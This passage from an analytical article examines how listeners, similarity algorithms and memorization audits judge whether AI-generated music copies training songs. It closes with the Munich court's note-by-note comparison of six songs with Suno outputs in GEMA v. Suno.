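The second experiment used one pair of photographs and a 10-point scale, and all 493 participants knew that one photograph was a copy. The average rating was 7.21 among participants who read that the original had taken two months to create, and 6.71 among those who read that it had taken ten minutes. Reading that the copy had cut sales of the original by more than 60 percent made no difference. The researchers dropped the sales question after seeing early results and focused on labor. If they then added participants to the labor comparison when it already looked promising, its reported p-value of 0.030 somewhat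 overstates the evidence.

In both experiments, the irrelevant information moved the average by about 5.5 percent of the scale's range. That is far less than the reversal Lund found, but it could decide a close case. Balganesh and colleagues suggest that this shift may occur because people who know about copying search harder for similarities or want to punish the copier.

Jurors in a case over AI music may learn early that the developer trained its model on the plaintiff's song. That is much like telling them that the second creator copied, even if the model didn't draw on the song for the output in question. A court could reduce the risk of bias by having jurors compare the songs before they hear about the training data.

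### How often listeners agree with courts

In *Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases* (2023), Yuan, Cronin and colleagues tested listeners on a larger set of disputes, 30 of them American. They counted 18 cases that had ended in a finding of infringement and 22 that had not.

Twenty-eight of the 51 participants heard excerpts from the recordings. The other 23 heard the melodies on a synthesized piano, in the same key and at the same speed, and read the lyrics separately. Everyone read a jury instruction, rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to 5, and said whether the second song infringed. Nearly all were native Chinese speakers and most had little musical training, so they were not typical American jurors.

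The researchers expected participants to agree with the courts most often when they heard only the melodies, because courts have traditionally emphasized melody. But the participants' yes-or-no answers matched the rulings 57.9 percent of the time for recordings, 57.5 percent for melodies and 51.5 percent for lyrics. Someone who answered "no infringement" every time would have matched 55 percent of the rulings.

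The similarity ratings were more informative. The researchers averaged the ratings for each pair of recordings and looked for the cutoff that best separated infringing from non-infringing pairs. This method matched 83 percent of the rulings. Listeners heard more similarity in the infringing pairs, but were more reluctant than the courts to call it infringement. A survey could use such ratings, but a jury has to give a verdict without being told where the cutoff is.

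Recordings may have predicted rulings better than melodies did because they contain harmony and other potentially relevant features that a bare melody lacks. But the arrangement may also have influenced the original judges and juries, in which case the participants agreed with them partly by making the same mistakes. Lund's experiment makes this second explanation credible, and agreement with rulings cannot rule it out.

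People are much better at recognizing when two songs are unrelated. In the 2020 study, the researchers also paired each defendant's song with a random plaintiff's song from another case, and participants got nearly all of these pairs right.

### Counting matching notes

Percent melodic identity, a measure that Patrick Savage and colleagues adapted from genetics, automates part of a musicologist's comparison. It puts both melodies in the same key, treats every note as equally long, and lines up the notes much as geneticists line up DNA sequences. Yuan and colleagues give the formula as

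PMI = 100 × ID / ((L1 + L2) / 2),

where ID is the number of identical notes in the alignment and L1 and L2 are the lengths of the two melodies.

Take song A from the invented example in the previous section, whose notes are G E G A G E D C. Suppose an AI output has the same phrase without the third note. If a program compares the notes strictly in order, only the first two match, because every later note is one place off. The alignment algorithm can insert a gap:

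| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song A | G | E | G | A | G | E | D | C |
| AI output | G | E | – | A | G | E | D | C |
| Identical | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The algorithm scores alignments to choose between them. If a match earns one point and a mismatch or gap loses one, this alignment scores 7 − 1 = 6. Without the gap at position 3, there are two matches, five mismatches and one leftover note, for a score of −4. The algorithm finds the best alignment by first aligning the shortest openings of the two melodies, then extending them one note at a time. The PMI is the number of matching notes divided by the average length of the two melodies, which here is 7 / 7.5, or 93.3 percent.

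Songs A and B from the previous section have a PMI of 87.5 percent. PMI uses the highest of the three counts an expert could report for them, because it doesn't account for rhythm or prior art.

PMI does avoid the problem in Lund's experiment, since changing the key, tempo or instruments doesn't affect the score. In the 2023 study, PMI correlated strongly with listeners' similarity ratings for the bare melodies (r = 0.77) and more weakly with their ratings for the recordings (r = 0.41). The researchers also tested Musly, a program that compares the overall sound of recordings, mainly timbre and rhythm. Its scores barely correlated with listeners' ratings of the recordings (r = 0.065).

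A PMI cutoff of 44.6 percent best matched the 40 rulings. The "Dark Horse" case was not among them, so it offers a small independent check. The two ostinatos match on 12 of 16 notes, which gives a PMI of at least 75 percent. The cutoff would therefore have predicted infringement, which was the jury's verdict against Katy Perry before judges overruled it.

The "signature phrase" from the "Blurred Lines" case has a PMI of 45 percent, barely above the cutoff. The two versions average 11 notes, so that score means five notes match. Four matches would give 36 percent, which is below the cutoff, so one coincidental note can change the result for phrases this short. The researchers calculated that random melodies from the same scales would match as well as the two versions do about one time in five.

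### Giving rare patterns more weight

PMI counts a note in an ordinary scale as heavily as a note in an unusual leap. Müllensiefen and Pendzich (2009), in *Court decisions on music plagiarism and the predictive value of similarity algorithms*, had already tried a way around this. They divided each melody into short sequences of intervals, the distances between successive notes, and gave each sequence a weight according to its rarity in a database of 14,063 pop songs:

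weight = log(songs in the database / songs containing the sequence).

In slides about the work, Pendzich and Müllensiefen (2009) applied the formula to "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star". The song opens with a repeated note and a leap of seven semitones, a pattern with a weight of 1.57. The far more common pattern of a repeated note followed by a fall of two semitones has a weight of 0.16.

One version of their measure divides the weight of the sequences the two songs share by the weight of all sequences in the plaintiff's song. If the plaintiff's melody consisted of just these two patterns, a song that shared only the leap would score 1.57/1.73, or 91 percent, and one that shared only the common pattern would score 9 percent.

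This works as a crude automatic search for prior art. It would be especially useful for AI music, where many resemblances come from patterns common to a genre. But a database of pop songs can miss an old hymn or nursery rhyme, and this version of the measure also ignored rhythm.

Pendzich and Müllensiefen's best similarity measure matched 18 of 20 American rulings. They concluded that courts often ask how much of the plaintiff's song reappears in the defendant's, not how similar the two songs are overall. That makes legal sense, because a defendant cannot excuse taking a chorus by adding a lot of original music around it.

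### How much agreement with old rulings is worth

These accuracy figures are inflated because the researchers chose each cutoff using the same rulings they were trying to predict. On the 40 cases from 2023, even a program that gave every pair a random score would match about 60 percent of the rulings on average if it used the best possible cutoff.

The table shows how far each method exceeds chance. "Constant answer" is the share of rulings someone would match by always giving the more common result. The last column is the probability that random scores with the best cutoff would match at least as many rulings as the method did.

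| Study and method | Rulings matched | Constant answer | Chance of doing as well with random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müllensiefen and Pendzich, weighted sequences | 18 of 20 (90%) | 65% | 0.2% |
| Savage and colleagues (2018), PMI | 16 of 20 (80%) | 65% | 6% |
| Yuan and colleagues (2020), PMI | 12 of 17 (71%) | 53% | 25% |
| Yuan and colleagues (2023), PMI | 30 of 40 (75%) | 55% | 0.7% |
| Yuan and colleagues (2023), Musly | 27 of 40 (68%) | 55% | 11% |
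| Yuan and colleagues (2023), ratings of recordings | 33 of 40 (83%) | 55% | 0.02% |

Melodic similarity is clearly related to how courts rule, since chance is a poor explanation for the 2023 result. But a random score would do at least as well as the 2020 result one time in four. The result in the first row is also likely inflated, because it comes from the best of several measures that Müllensiefen and Pendzich tried on the same 20 cases. The studies share many of the same disputes, so they don't independently confirm each other. The samples are also small. Even without the problem of choosing a cutoff, matching 30 of 40 rulings is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 60 to 86 percent.

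In the 2020 data, a higher PMI did not reliably mean that a court was more likely to find infringement. Courts had found infringement in all five pairs with a PMI between 47 and 58 percent, but in only one of the five between 63 and 71 percent. The choice of cutoff also matters, since raising it from 46.8 to 60 percent would reduce the number of rulings it matches from 12 to seven.

This is partly because rulings depend on more than similarity. Listeners rated the two melodies in *Repp v. Webber* 4.35 out of 5 for similarity, the same as a pair with identical melodies, but the defendant won. Yuan and colleagues attribute his win, and the Bee Gees' in *Selle v. Gibb*, to how unlikely the defendants were to have known the earlier songs. A developer that trained its model on the earlier song could not use that defense, so a similarity cutoff that reproduces these rulings could be too lenient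 for AI outputs.

Some of the recorded results are also doubtful. Yuan and colleagues note that the correctness of the "Blurred Lines" verdict remains contested. They count *Swirsky v. Carey* as a finding of infringement, although the Ninth Circuit only sent the case back for trial. They also include a Japanese dispute that never reached a ruling, because the publisher admitted that its songwriter had copied. Correcting one or two labels would change the accuracy by as much as five percentage points.

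The sample is least informative about the difference between style and copying. The researchers left out cases that focused on whether the shared material was protectable, such as those where the similarities also appeared in public-domain works. Musicologize's *Are computers really better at judging copyright infringement cases than humans?* calls this exclusion "dicey", since judging substantial similarity always involves considering how common the shared material is. The sample still includes *Vargas v. Pfizer*, in which two drum tracks had nearly identical rhythms and sounds, but the judge ruled for the defendants because the pattern was common enough for them to have created it independently.

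Since the clearest disputes rarely reach a ruling, software that performs badly on litigated songs might do well on ordinary ones. Software that performs well on litigated songs might also do badly on ordinary ones, because a company that screens millions of AI tracks will mostly encounter unrelated songs in the same genre, and even a low false alarm rate would produce many false alarms. Yuan and colleagues suggest replacing litigated songs with cover songs or deliberately altered songs, so that researchers know how each pair came to be similar.

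### Detectors that learn from altered songs

Lu, Geist and colleagues (2025), in *MelodySim*, used altered songs to train a detector that compares audio directly, without transcribing the melodies first. Real disputes could not have supplied enough examples. One collection they describe has 116 court cases, only 32 of which ended in a finding of infringement. *Fine-Grained Music Plagiarism Detection* (2021) had also noted the shortage of rulings and introduced its own dataset to get around it.

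Lu and colleagues started with 1,568 instrumental pieces and made three altered versions of each, for 6,272 files in all. Their software identified the melody and kept it largely intact while changing instruments, removing other parts, splitting long notes and rearranging the notes within chords. It also shifted the pitch by up to four semitones and the speed by up to 10 percent. In a user study, listeners confirmed that the versions had similar melodies.

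The training examples were groups of three 10-second segments. The first segment, called the anchor, came from one version of a piece. The positive example was the corresponding segment from another version, and the negative example came from a different piece. A neural network converts each segment into a list of numbers, and training minimizes

L = max(d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + 1, 0),

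where d is the distance between two lists. If the positive example is at distance 0.4 and the negative one at 0.9, the loss is 0.5, and training adjusts the network to bring the positive example closer or push the negative one away. Once the negative example is at least one unit farther away than the positive one, the loss is zero.

The detector then compares every segment of one song with every segment of another. It flags the songs if more than 20 percent of the segments in each have a match in the other.

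The paper reports high accuracy on test pieces from the same dataset, but the network's performance on pieces that sound alike only because they share a genre is unknown. The altered versions keep the original's chords as well as its melody, and the software never removes the bass. The negative examples come from different pieces, which usually differ in melody, chords and bass. The network can therefore reduce its loss by recognizing a chord progression or bass line, even though anyone may use a common one. Training it to make the legal distinction would require negative examples with the same chords, beat and instruments but a different melody.

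The rule for flagging whole songs causes further errors. A three-minute song has 18 segments, so at least four must match to reach the 20 percent limit. An output that used a copied hook only once would probably pass, although a court could still find that it infringed. False matches also add up across segments. If 1 percent of comparisons between unrelated segments produced a match, an average of about 17 percent of a song's segments would match at least one of the other song's 18 segments, which is close to the limit.

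Lu and colleagues suggest that such a detector could help experts in lawsuits or stop a generator from releasing plagiarized output. The second use is easier to justify because a generator that wrongly rejects a track can just make another, while a false match in court could help a plaintiff win a case over a common chord progression.

### No comparable test on AI music

None of these experiments gave listeners or musicologists AI-generated songs alongside their possible sources. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World describes an experiment on how people judge AI-generated works for merit and substantial similarity, but it used an art appreciation test.

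To measure how much arrangement and knowledge of the training data affect listeners' judgments, an experiment would need to vary melody and arrangement separately across pairs of AI outputs and training songs, and tell only some listeners what the model had trained on.

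## Experiments on memorization in music models

Engineers compare AI-generated audio with its possible sources, usually with software and sometimes with listeners. They want to know whether a model reproduces its training data, which is a narrower question than whether an output infringes. Unlike an expert in a dispute between songwriters, they can often search the training data, run the model thousands of times, or train a second model on different music.

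### What a memorization test measures

The result of a memorization experiment can depend on what the researcher asks the model for, which recordings they compare the outputs with, how they measure resemblance, and how much resemblance they count as a copy.

A music model is more likely to reproduce memorized material when prompted with the caption, lyrics or opening seconds of a training song than with a vague prompt such as "upbeat pop", because these details narrow the possible outputs. Such specific prompts make a good stress test, but the resulting copying rate does not show how often ordinary users receive copies. Checking each output only against the song that supplied its prompt misses copies of other songs. Searching the whole training set finds those copies but also makes coincidental matches more likely.

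According to Modrzejewski and colleagues, the developers of MusicGen prompted it with excerpts from its training recordings and counted how many first-level tokens in the continuation matched the original. These tokens give a rough approximation of the sound, and five seconds of audio has 250 of them. With a cutoff of 80 percent, at least 200 must match, each in the same position. The same passage starting a fifth of a second late could fail the test, and so could the same melody on another instrument.

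Token matching therefore tests for a copied recording, but a songwriter needs a test for a copied composition, and that test must ignore most of what makes performances sound different.

| Measure | What it compares | Finds a copied recording? | Finds a copied song in a new arrangement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token matching | Codes for short slices of sound | Only if nearly exact | Rarely |
| Spectrogram similarity | Energy at each pitch level over time | Usually | Rarely |
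| General audio embedding | Overall sound and type of content | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Version identification | Features that cover versions share | Usually | Often |
| Melody distance | Sequences of notes | If the notes are available | Yes, if the melody is intact |

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a clip, so that similar clips get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two lists, q and r, by their cosine similarity:

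s(q, r) = (q · r) / (|q| |r|).

The cosine similarity of the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. A score of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. No general score marks two songs as copies, because some networks give high scores to almost any two pieces of music. The result can also depend on the choice of measure. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that token matching and general embeddings missed nearly all the copies that listeners had confirmed.

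### Training-set size and repetition

In *Generation or Replication*, Bralios, Wichern and colleagues (2023) trained versions of TANGO, a diffusion model, on its full training set of about 45,000 captioned clips and on smaller sets of 1,000 and 5,000. Each clip was around ten seconds long. They then prompted each version with the captions from its own training set. TANGO generates general sounds, such as sneezes and snoring, so the results apply to music only by analogy.

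They compared outputs with training clips in two ways. One used spectrograms, which are grids showing how much energy a sound has in each frequency band at each moment. The other used CLAP, an embedding network that learns to match sounds with written descriptions. Since a steady hum resembles many other hums, they also corrected each similarity score s:

corrected score = s − 0.5 × b,

where b is the output's average similarity to its five nearest neighbors in a collection of 1,000 unrelated clips. Suppose a hum and a sneeze both score 0.9 against a training clip. If b is 0.8 for the hum and 0.4 for the sneeze, their corrected scores are 0.5 and 0.7. The correction works a little like a search for prior art, since a match counts for less if unrelated sounds match almost as well. For spectrograms, the researchers set the cutoff at 0.5005 and then examined every pair above it.

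With 1,000 training clips, more than 90 percent of the outputs were almost identical to a training clip. With 5,000, the spectrogram and CLAP methods each flagged 178 outputs, and Bralios and colleagues confirmed 31 of the spectrogram matches and 28 of the CLAP matches. With the full set, each method flagged 2,278 outputs, but only about a dozen looked like copies. The researchers put the overall rate of copying at roughly 5 to 10 per 10,000 training clips.

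Copying clearly fell as the training set grew, but repetition may explain much of the effect. The models trained on the two smaller sets ran for as many steps as the one trained on the full set, so each clip in the smallest set probably came up about 45 times as often. This matters for music because a hit can appear many times in a scraped catalog, as the original, a remaster, a live version and multiple unofficial uploads. Repetition does not guarantee copying, though, since the researchers found 88 groups of duplicates in the full training set and no outputs that reproduced them.

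Bralios and colleagues concluded that spectrograms detect copies more reliably than embeddings do. The difference between 31 and 28 hardly supports that. Their better evidence is that spectrogram scores separated copies from other sounds more clearly in the 1,000-clip version.

Only two of the confirmed copies were on both lists, so the two methods together found 57. Ecologists estimate the size of a fish population from how many marked fish turn up in a second catch, and the same calculation here gives 31 × 28 / 2, or 434 copies. This estimate is probably too high, because it assumes the methods work independently, whereas they tend to find different kinds of resemblance. Still, the small overlap suggests that both methods missed many copies.

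### Measuring a copied melody

Ou and Wang (2025), in *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM*, tested for copied compositions. Their model, PhraseLDM, generates notes instead of audio and trained on about 800 pop songs, so they could compare melodies without transcribing them. They define the similarity of melodies A and B as

similarity = 1 − WER(A, B).

Word error rate (WER) is a measure from speech recognition. It counts the word replacements, insertions and deletions needed to turn one text into another, then divides by the number of words in the reference text. Ou and Wang apply it to the symbols that describe a melody. The arithmetic is easier to follow if each note counts as one word.

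Suppose song A from the earlier invented example, G E G A G E D C, is in the training set, and the model produces G E G A G E D E. One of the eight notes differs, so the word error rate is 1/8, or 0.125, and the similarity is 0.875.

That might still be a coincidence if many songs use the same pattern. Ou and Wang therefore calculate

ratio = d1 / d2,

where d1 is the word error rate between the output and the nearest training song, and d2 is the rate for the second nearest. They classify the output as memorized if the ratio is below 1/3. If the second-nearest song in the example is G E C A F E C G, four notes differ and d2 is 0.5. The ratio is 0.125 / 0.5, or 0.25, so the output counts as memorized. A tune that follows a common pattern should be about equally close to several songs, whereas a copied tune should be much closer to one.

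The next table applies the test to invented melodies of 100 notes each.

| Output | Changes needed to match the nearest song | Changes needed to match the second nearest | Ratio | Memorized? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of one song | 10 | 60 | 0.17 | Yes |
| The same near-copy, with another version of the song in the training set | 10 | 14 | 0.71 | No |
| New melody with a copied 20-note chorus | 52 | 65 | 0.80 | No |
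| Formulaic melody | 40 | 44 | 0.91 | No |

The test classifies the near-copy and the formulaic melody correctly but fails in the two middle rows, which describe the situations most likely to matter in court. Famous songs exist in many versions, and a copied chorus can infringe even if the rest of the song is new.

Ou and Wang generated 20 songs with each version of their model. In the version that represents each instrument's part in a bar with 64 numbers, the test classified none of the songs as memorized. With 128 numbers, it classified 20 percent as memorized after 140,000 training steps and 55 percent after 170,000. (The text of the paper gives the second figure as 50 percent.) With samples this small, zero out of 20 is compatible with a true rate as high as 14 percent. The test also classified one of 20 real songs as memorized.

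The version that copied most also scored better on the paper's quality measures, so a developer choosing between the two versions on those scores alone would have picked it. Its phrases were statistically closer to those in real songs, and it repeated whole sections more often, as real songs do.

### Audits that found little copying

Some developers have searched their own models' output for copies and reported finding few or none. For Stable Audio 2, *Long-form music generation with latent diffusion* (2024) describes a search focused on 5,566 repeated clips in the training set, since models are more likely to memorize repeated material. The developers generated music from the prompts for those clips, used CLAP to find the 50 outputs closest to the training data, listened to them, and heard no copies. *Stable Audio Open* (2024) reports the same result for a related open model, after a search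 that also used 11,000 random prompts from the training set.

Listening is a good final check, but the developers heard only the 50 outputs that CLAP ranked highest, less than half a percent of the 11,000. If ten outputs had contained a copied melody, and each had a one-in-ten chance of reaching the top 50, there would be a 35 percent chance that the developers heard none of them. Neither audit provides much evidence about whether compositions were copied. CLAP would probably do better at finding duplicated recordings, and *Stable Audio Open* describes its analysis as a search for exact copies.

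Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2025) audited YuE, their open model that turns lyrics into full songs, with a method better suited to compositions. They gave the model the original lyrics of training songs along with 30 seconds of audio, a combination they expected to encourage copying. They used ByteCover2, a program that recognizes cover versions, to compare 1,200 training items with 1,200 corresponding outputs, and looked at the highest 1 percent of similarity scores.

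Those scores were well below those for Covers80, a collection of known cover versions. They were moderate even compared with those for GTZAN, a collection the developers used to show how similar songs within a genre are. The developers noticed some short repeated figures, particularly percussion loops, but concluded that YuE recombines musical patterns instead of copying whole songs.

The developers' way of summarizing the scores could hide a lot of copying. They compared every training item with every output, which gives 1,200 × 1,200, or 1.44 million pairs, and the plot shows the top 1 percent, or 14,400 scores. Only 1,200 pairs match an output with the song that supplied its prompt. If every output had copied its own source, those pairs would make up about 8 percent of the plotted scores, too few to move the median much. If 60 outputs had copied, their pairs would make up 0.4 percent.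 The developers also set no threshold for counting an output as a copy, so the audit does not show how many outputs were copies.

*Ghost in the Encoder* (Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues, 2026) describes later work which found that YuE and Suno can output known songs when given their lyrics. This finding is hard to reconcile with the audit's conclusion. The audit also supplied the original lyrics, so weak prompts cannot explain why it found so little.

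Both results could be correct. The audit examined the overall distribution for a large group of training songs, while the later work tested whether the model could reproduce particular well-known ones. A model might copy a few hits and almost nothing else. ByteCover2 also compares entire songs, so a copied chorus in an otherwise different track would have less effect on its score. To resolve the conflict, the developers could publish the 1,200 scores comparing each output with its own source, separate famous songs from obscure ones, and have listeners check the closest pairs.

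### Steering outputs away from the training data

A developer that knows its model memorizes songs could try to prevent copying during generation. Messina, Ronchini and colleagues (2025) tested this on Stable Audio Open in *Mitigating Data Replication in Text-to-Audio Generative Diffusion Models Through Anti-Memorization Guidance*.

Under anti-memorization guidance, each time the diffusion model removes some noise, the software estimates what the finished audio will sound like and uses CLAP to find the nearest training clip. If the similarity exceeds a cutoff, which ranges from 0.4 to 0.5, the software changes the model's noise estimate:

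new estimate = old estimate + g_spe + g_dup + g_sim.

The term g_spe weakens the influence of the user's prompt, in case a very specific prompt is causing the model to reproduce a memorized clip. g_dup pushes the result away from the caption of the nearest clip, and g_sim pushes it directly toward a lower similarity score.

The researchers chose 60 clips that seemed especially likely to trigger memorization. Using all three adjustments lowered the average CLAP similarity from 0.69 to 0.40. Using g_sim alone lowered it to 0.41. Weakening the prompt had no effect on the average.

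The CLAP scores overstate the improvement, because the software also used CLAP to steer its output. On MERT, a different music embedding, the average fell only from 0.95 to 0.89. The method also made the output match the prompt less closely. A measure of this match fell from 0.32 to 0.14, so a user who asked for a banjo tune might get something else. The paper's abstract says the method does not compromise this match, but the results section describes the trade-off.

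It is also unclear how much copying there was to prevent, since the model's developers listened for copies and heard none. Messina and colleagues show one output that closely follows a training clip from moment to moment, but they did not have listeners confirm that the other outputs were copies. A score of 0.69 may often mean only that two clips fit the same caption.

CLAP responds strongly to timbre, so this kind of guidance might change the instruments and leave a copied melody intact. That would help against a record label's claim over the recording, but not against a songwriter's claim over the melody. The experiment did not compare melodies. Guidance also doesn't change the model's parameters, so it would not be a defense to a claim that the model itself contains copies.

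### Watermarks that survive training

Someone who suspects that a developer trained a model on their recordings usually can't search the training data. *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models* (Epple, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether musicians could instead hide a signal in their recordings before release and later look for it in a model's outputs.

The researchers took about 5,400 ten-second clips, set some aside for testing, and used the rest to give MusicGen additional training. They trained one copy of the model on clean clips and another on a set in which half the clips carried a watermark. They then gave both models the openings of watermarked clips that neither had trained on, and used a detector to check the continuations for the watermark.

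They report AUC, the probability that a random output from the watermarked model scores higher on the detector than a random output from the clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. A steady, audible tone at 440 hertz gave 0.78, and a tone at 10 hertz, too low for people to hear, gave 0.71. AudioSeal, an advanced inaudible watermark, gave 0.49, no better than chance. Applying AudioSeal 50 times to each clip raised this to 0.71 but badly distorted the music.

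AudioSeal probably failed because an inaudible watermark consists of the fine detail that MusicGen discards when it turns audio into tokens. AudioSeal's detector was right only 57 percent of the time after compression alone, before any training. The 10-hertz tone survived, but a developer could remove it with a simple filter.

The experiment has good controls. When the researchers gave the model trained on the 440-hertz tone an opening with an 880-hertz tone, the AUC was 0.51, about chance, so the model had learned that frequency and not a general habit of continuing tones. They also tested the effect of generating many outputs and keeping the best match. For a watermark that switches between two tones, keeping the highest-scoring of 20 continuations raised the AUC from 0.57 to 0.73. The comparison is fair because the clean model also got 20 attempts. A plaintiff who submits the closest of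 1,000 outputs usually has no clean model for comparison.

Scale is the main obstacle. The AUC was 0.68 when 10 percent of the clips contained the 440-hertz tone, but one musician's catalog would be a far smaller part of a commercial training set. The model also trained on the marked clips last, which may have made them easier to retain.

A surviving watermark would work like the fake telephone listings in *Feist*, proving copying through material that has no creative value. It would show that the developer trained on marked recordings, which would be useful against a company that keeps its training data secret. But it would not show that any output contains a protected melody.

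### Artist identity and song identity

A model could also learn what is typical of an artist without memorizing any one song. Vohra and colleagues looked for this in ACE-Step 1.5, an open model that turns lyrics into songs. They gave it the lyrics of 2,000 songs, 20 each by 100 popular artists, after disguising any mention of the artists' own names. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the artist from the numbers inside the model and tested it on songs it had not seen.

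| Information given to the classifier | Artists identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 1% |
| Word frequencies in the lyrics | 8.5% |
| Word representations entering the lyric encoder | 15.3% |
| Output of the lyric encoder | 34.4% |
| Embeddings of the generated audio | 10.9% |
| Embeddings of the original recordings | 44.9% |

Accuracy more than doubled inside the lyric encoder, the part of the model that prepares the words for the music generator, so ACE-Step had apparently learned to associate kinds of lyrics with particular artists. Genre explains some of the result but not all of it. Among 20 hip-hop artists, the classifier was right 58.5 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for guessing. It did worst on country artists, at 33.8 percent.

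The evidence for imitation in the finished music is much weaker. The classifier identified 10.9 percent of artists from the generated audio, not far above the 8.5 percent it identified from word counts. Since the generated songs contain the original lyrics, the audio classifier may have recognized the words or their rhythm rather than an imitated voice. A test with new lyrics would separate these explanations. The experiment also shows only that the model's encoder contains artist information, not that the model uses it.

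Vohra and colleagues separately tested for copying of individual songs, using a program that recognizes different versions of a song. For each output, the program ranked all 2,000 originals by similarity. The correct original was in the top ten for 2.2 percent of outputs, compared with 0.5 percent by chance. When ACE-Step also wrote its own caption and chose a tempo and key from the lyrics, the figure rose to 5.5 percent, but the classifier's accuracy at naming the artist fell slightly, from 10.9 to 10.1 percent.

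So an output can resemble a song more closely without resembling the artist more closely. In informal listening, the researchers heard more of the original music and structure in songs generated with captions, but often with an unexpected voice or different instruments. They suggest that the captions may help the model recognize a song from its training data. That is uncertain, partly because nobody outside the company knows which songs ACE-Step was trained on. Shared lyrics could also explain some of the matches, much as Suno argued in Munich, but they can't alone explain the increase because the lyrics were the same with and without captions.

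A copyright claim depends on resemblance to a particular song. Resemblance to an artist's general style isn't enough, even if a classifier can accurately identify the artist. The study gives some support to the musicians suing Suno over their identities, because it shows that a music model can contain information specific to an artist. But it tested another company's model with lyrics as prompts, whereas those musicians prompted Suno with names.

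### From a similarity score to a legal finding

Human music can also exceed a memorization threshold. Fernandes, Briot and colleagues (2026), in *From One-Shot Generation to Incremental Music Composition*, trained a language model to write and edit Irish traditional tunes. To check for memorization, they measured the longest series of notes that an output shared with a training tune, in the same order but possibly with other notes in between, and flagged any output with an overlap above 0.8. Among human tunes kept out of training, 15.6 percent exceeded the threshold in one comparison and 27.6 percent in another.

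Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are copies, and the test flags all of them along with 15.6 percent of the other 9,900. That makes 1,544 false alarms, so only 6 percent of the flagged outputs are copies. Irish tunes share an unusual amount of material, so the problem may be smaller in other genres. For this reason, Fernandes and colleagues compare their model's results with the human baseline, and they state that overlap is not plagiarism.

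Even a correct match may involve notes that nobody owns, and none of these measures checks whether the notes were original to the plaintiff. Bralios and colleagues and Ou and Wang discount common patterns, which helps rule out coincidence. But this doesn't replace a search for prior art, because they use only a training set or a small collection of other sounds.

A low score doesn't rule out infringement either, since a test of whole songs or clips can miss a copied chorus. Audits also report how often a model copies, but a lawsuit is about particular works, so a developer whose model copies one song in 100,000 could truthfully call copying rare and still lose to the owner of that song. Modrzejewski and colleagues caution that a memorization test is evidence only about the conditions tested, so it cannot prove that a model will never reproduce protected music.

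The thresholds have no legal basis. Researchers chose 80 percent of tokens, a ratio of one third and an overlap of 0.8 to sort large numbers of outputs, not to reproduce court decisions. Their experiments are most useful for proving copying in fact, especially when they include a model that never trained on the song or a baseline of human music. The Munich judges considered memorization research but still had to decide whether the outputs copied protected expression.

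## The Munich court's comparison of six songs with Suno's outputs

On July 31, 2026, Munich Regional Court I (Landgericht München I, or LG München I) became the first court to compare AI-generated songs with human ones note by note. Its judgment in *GEMA v. Suno*, LG München I (2026), shows excerpts from the originals and the outputs on parallel staves. The six works are "Atemlos durch die Nacht", a hit in the sentimental German pop style called Schlager; Boney M.'s "Daddy Cool" and "Rasputin"; Alphaville's "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young"; and the refrain of Lou Bega's "Mambo No. 5". GEMA sued over the music, not the lyrics, and used recordings only to illustrate the compositions.

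### How GEMA obtained the outputs

GEMA's staff and lawyers used versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's generator. For each song they entered the complete original lyrics, the title and a short style label, but did not specify melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. They entered each prompt several times without changing it. At two recordings per prompt, they should have received 676.

| Song | Style label | Identical prompts | Recordings at two per prompt |
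|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager | 176 | 352 |
| "Big in Japan" | 80s, Synth pop, male voices | 124 | 248 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 70s, Disco, Electronic, Soul, Funk | 14 | 28 |
| "Forever Young" | 80s, Synth pop, male voices | 12 | 24 |
| "Rasputin" | Disco, late 70s | 8 | 16 |
| "Mambo No. 5" (refrain) | Latino Pop | 4 | 8 |

Suno told the court that GEMA had provoked the similarities with thousands of complex prompts over several months. The judges called this claim simply wrong. An analysis in Suno's exhibits listed 3,779 prompts, but only 338 concerned the six songs.

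GEMA then chose, for each song, the one output it thought showed the infringement most strikingly. It maintained that other outputs infringed too, but it did not submit them. So the judges heard the best match for each song but did not learn how many other outputs closely resembled the original.

The test also depended on a user supplying all the lyrics. GEMA pointed to online tutorials on making cover versions this way. Suno called the practice unusual and said it had a filter against copyrighted lyrics, but GEMA replied that no such filter existed when it sued. The outputs are good evidence of what the two versions could reproduce, but not of how often someone who asks for 1980s synth-pop would get "Forever Young".

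### Which parts of the songs were original

Suno denied that any of the six songs was original enough for copyright. To be protected under European Union law, a work must be its author's own intellectual creation and reflect free creative choices. As in American law, a creative arrangement of familiar elements can qualify, but very simple note sequences and well-known rhythms cannot.

The judges found all six songs original. Suno's own music expert had conceded some originality in five of them.

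| Song | What the judges considered most creative | What Suno's expert conceded |
|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | A build-up through four distinct sections that continues after the refrain | The "bis ein neuer Tag erwacht" hook and the second half of the refrain, among other parts |
| "Daddy Cool" | Verse phrases that start after the downbeat, answered by a refrain that starts on it | The string parts, and very slight originality in the vocals |
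| "Rasputin" | A folk-like verse joined to a new refrain | No concession mentioned |
| "Big in Japan" | A melody that intensifies in three stages while the chord changes speed up | The intro, the interlude riff and the vocal melody |
| "Forever Young" | A falling sequence of thirds, varied in all three sections | The intro figures, the closing trumpet melody and slight originality in intervals and rhythm |
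| "Mambo No. 5" (refrain) | Insistent repetition of a two-bar motif over a two-note bass | Slight originality in the refrain melody |

Several descriptions in the middle column are worryingly general. Answering a question with a refrain and making a melody grow more intense are techniques that any songwriter may use. The judges also specified notes, rhythms and chords, and that detail is a much safer basis for protection than the summaries.

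The expert's concessions also help GEMA less than they appear to. Although one original part is enough to make a song a work, an output infringes only if it takes an original part. The "Forever Young" output leaves out the closing trumpet melody, and Suno argued that it has no counterpart to the intro either. GEMA's case over that song therefore depends on the judges' own assessment of the vocal melody.

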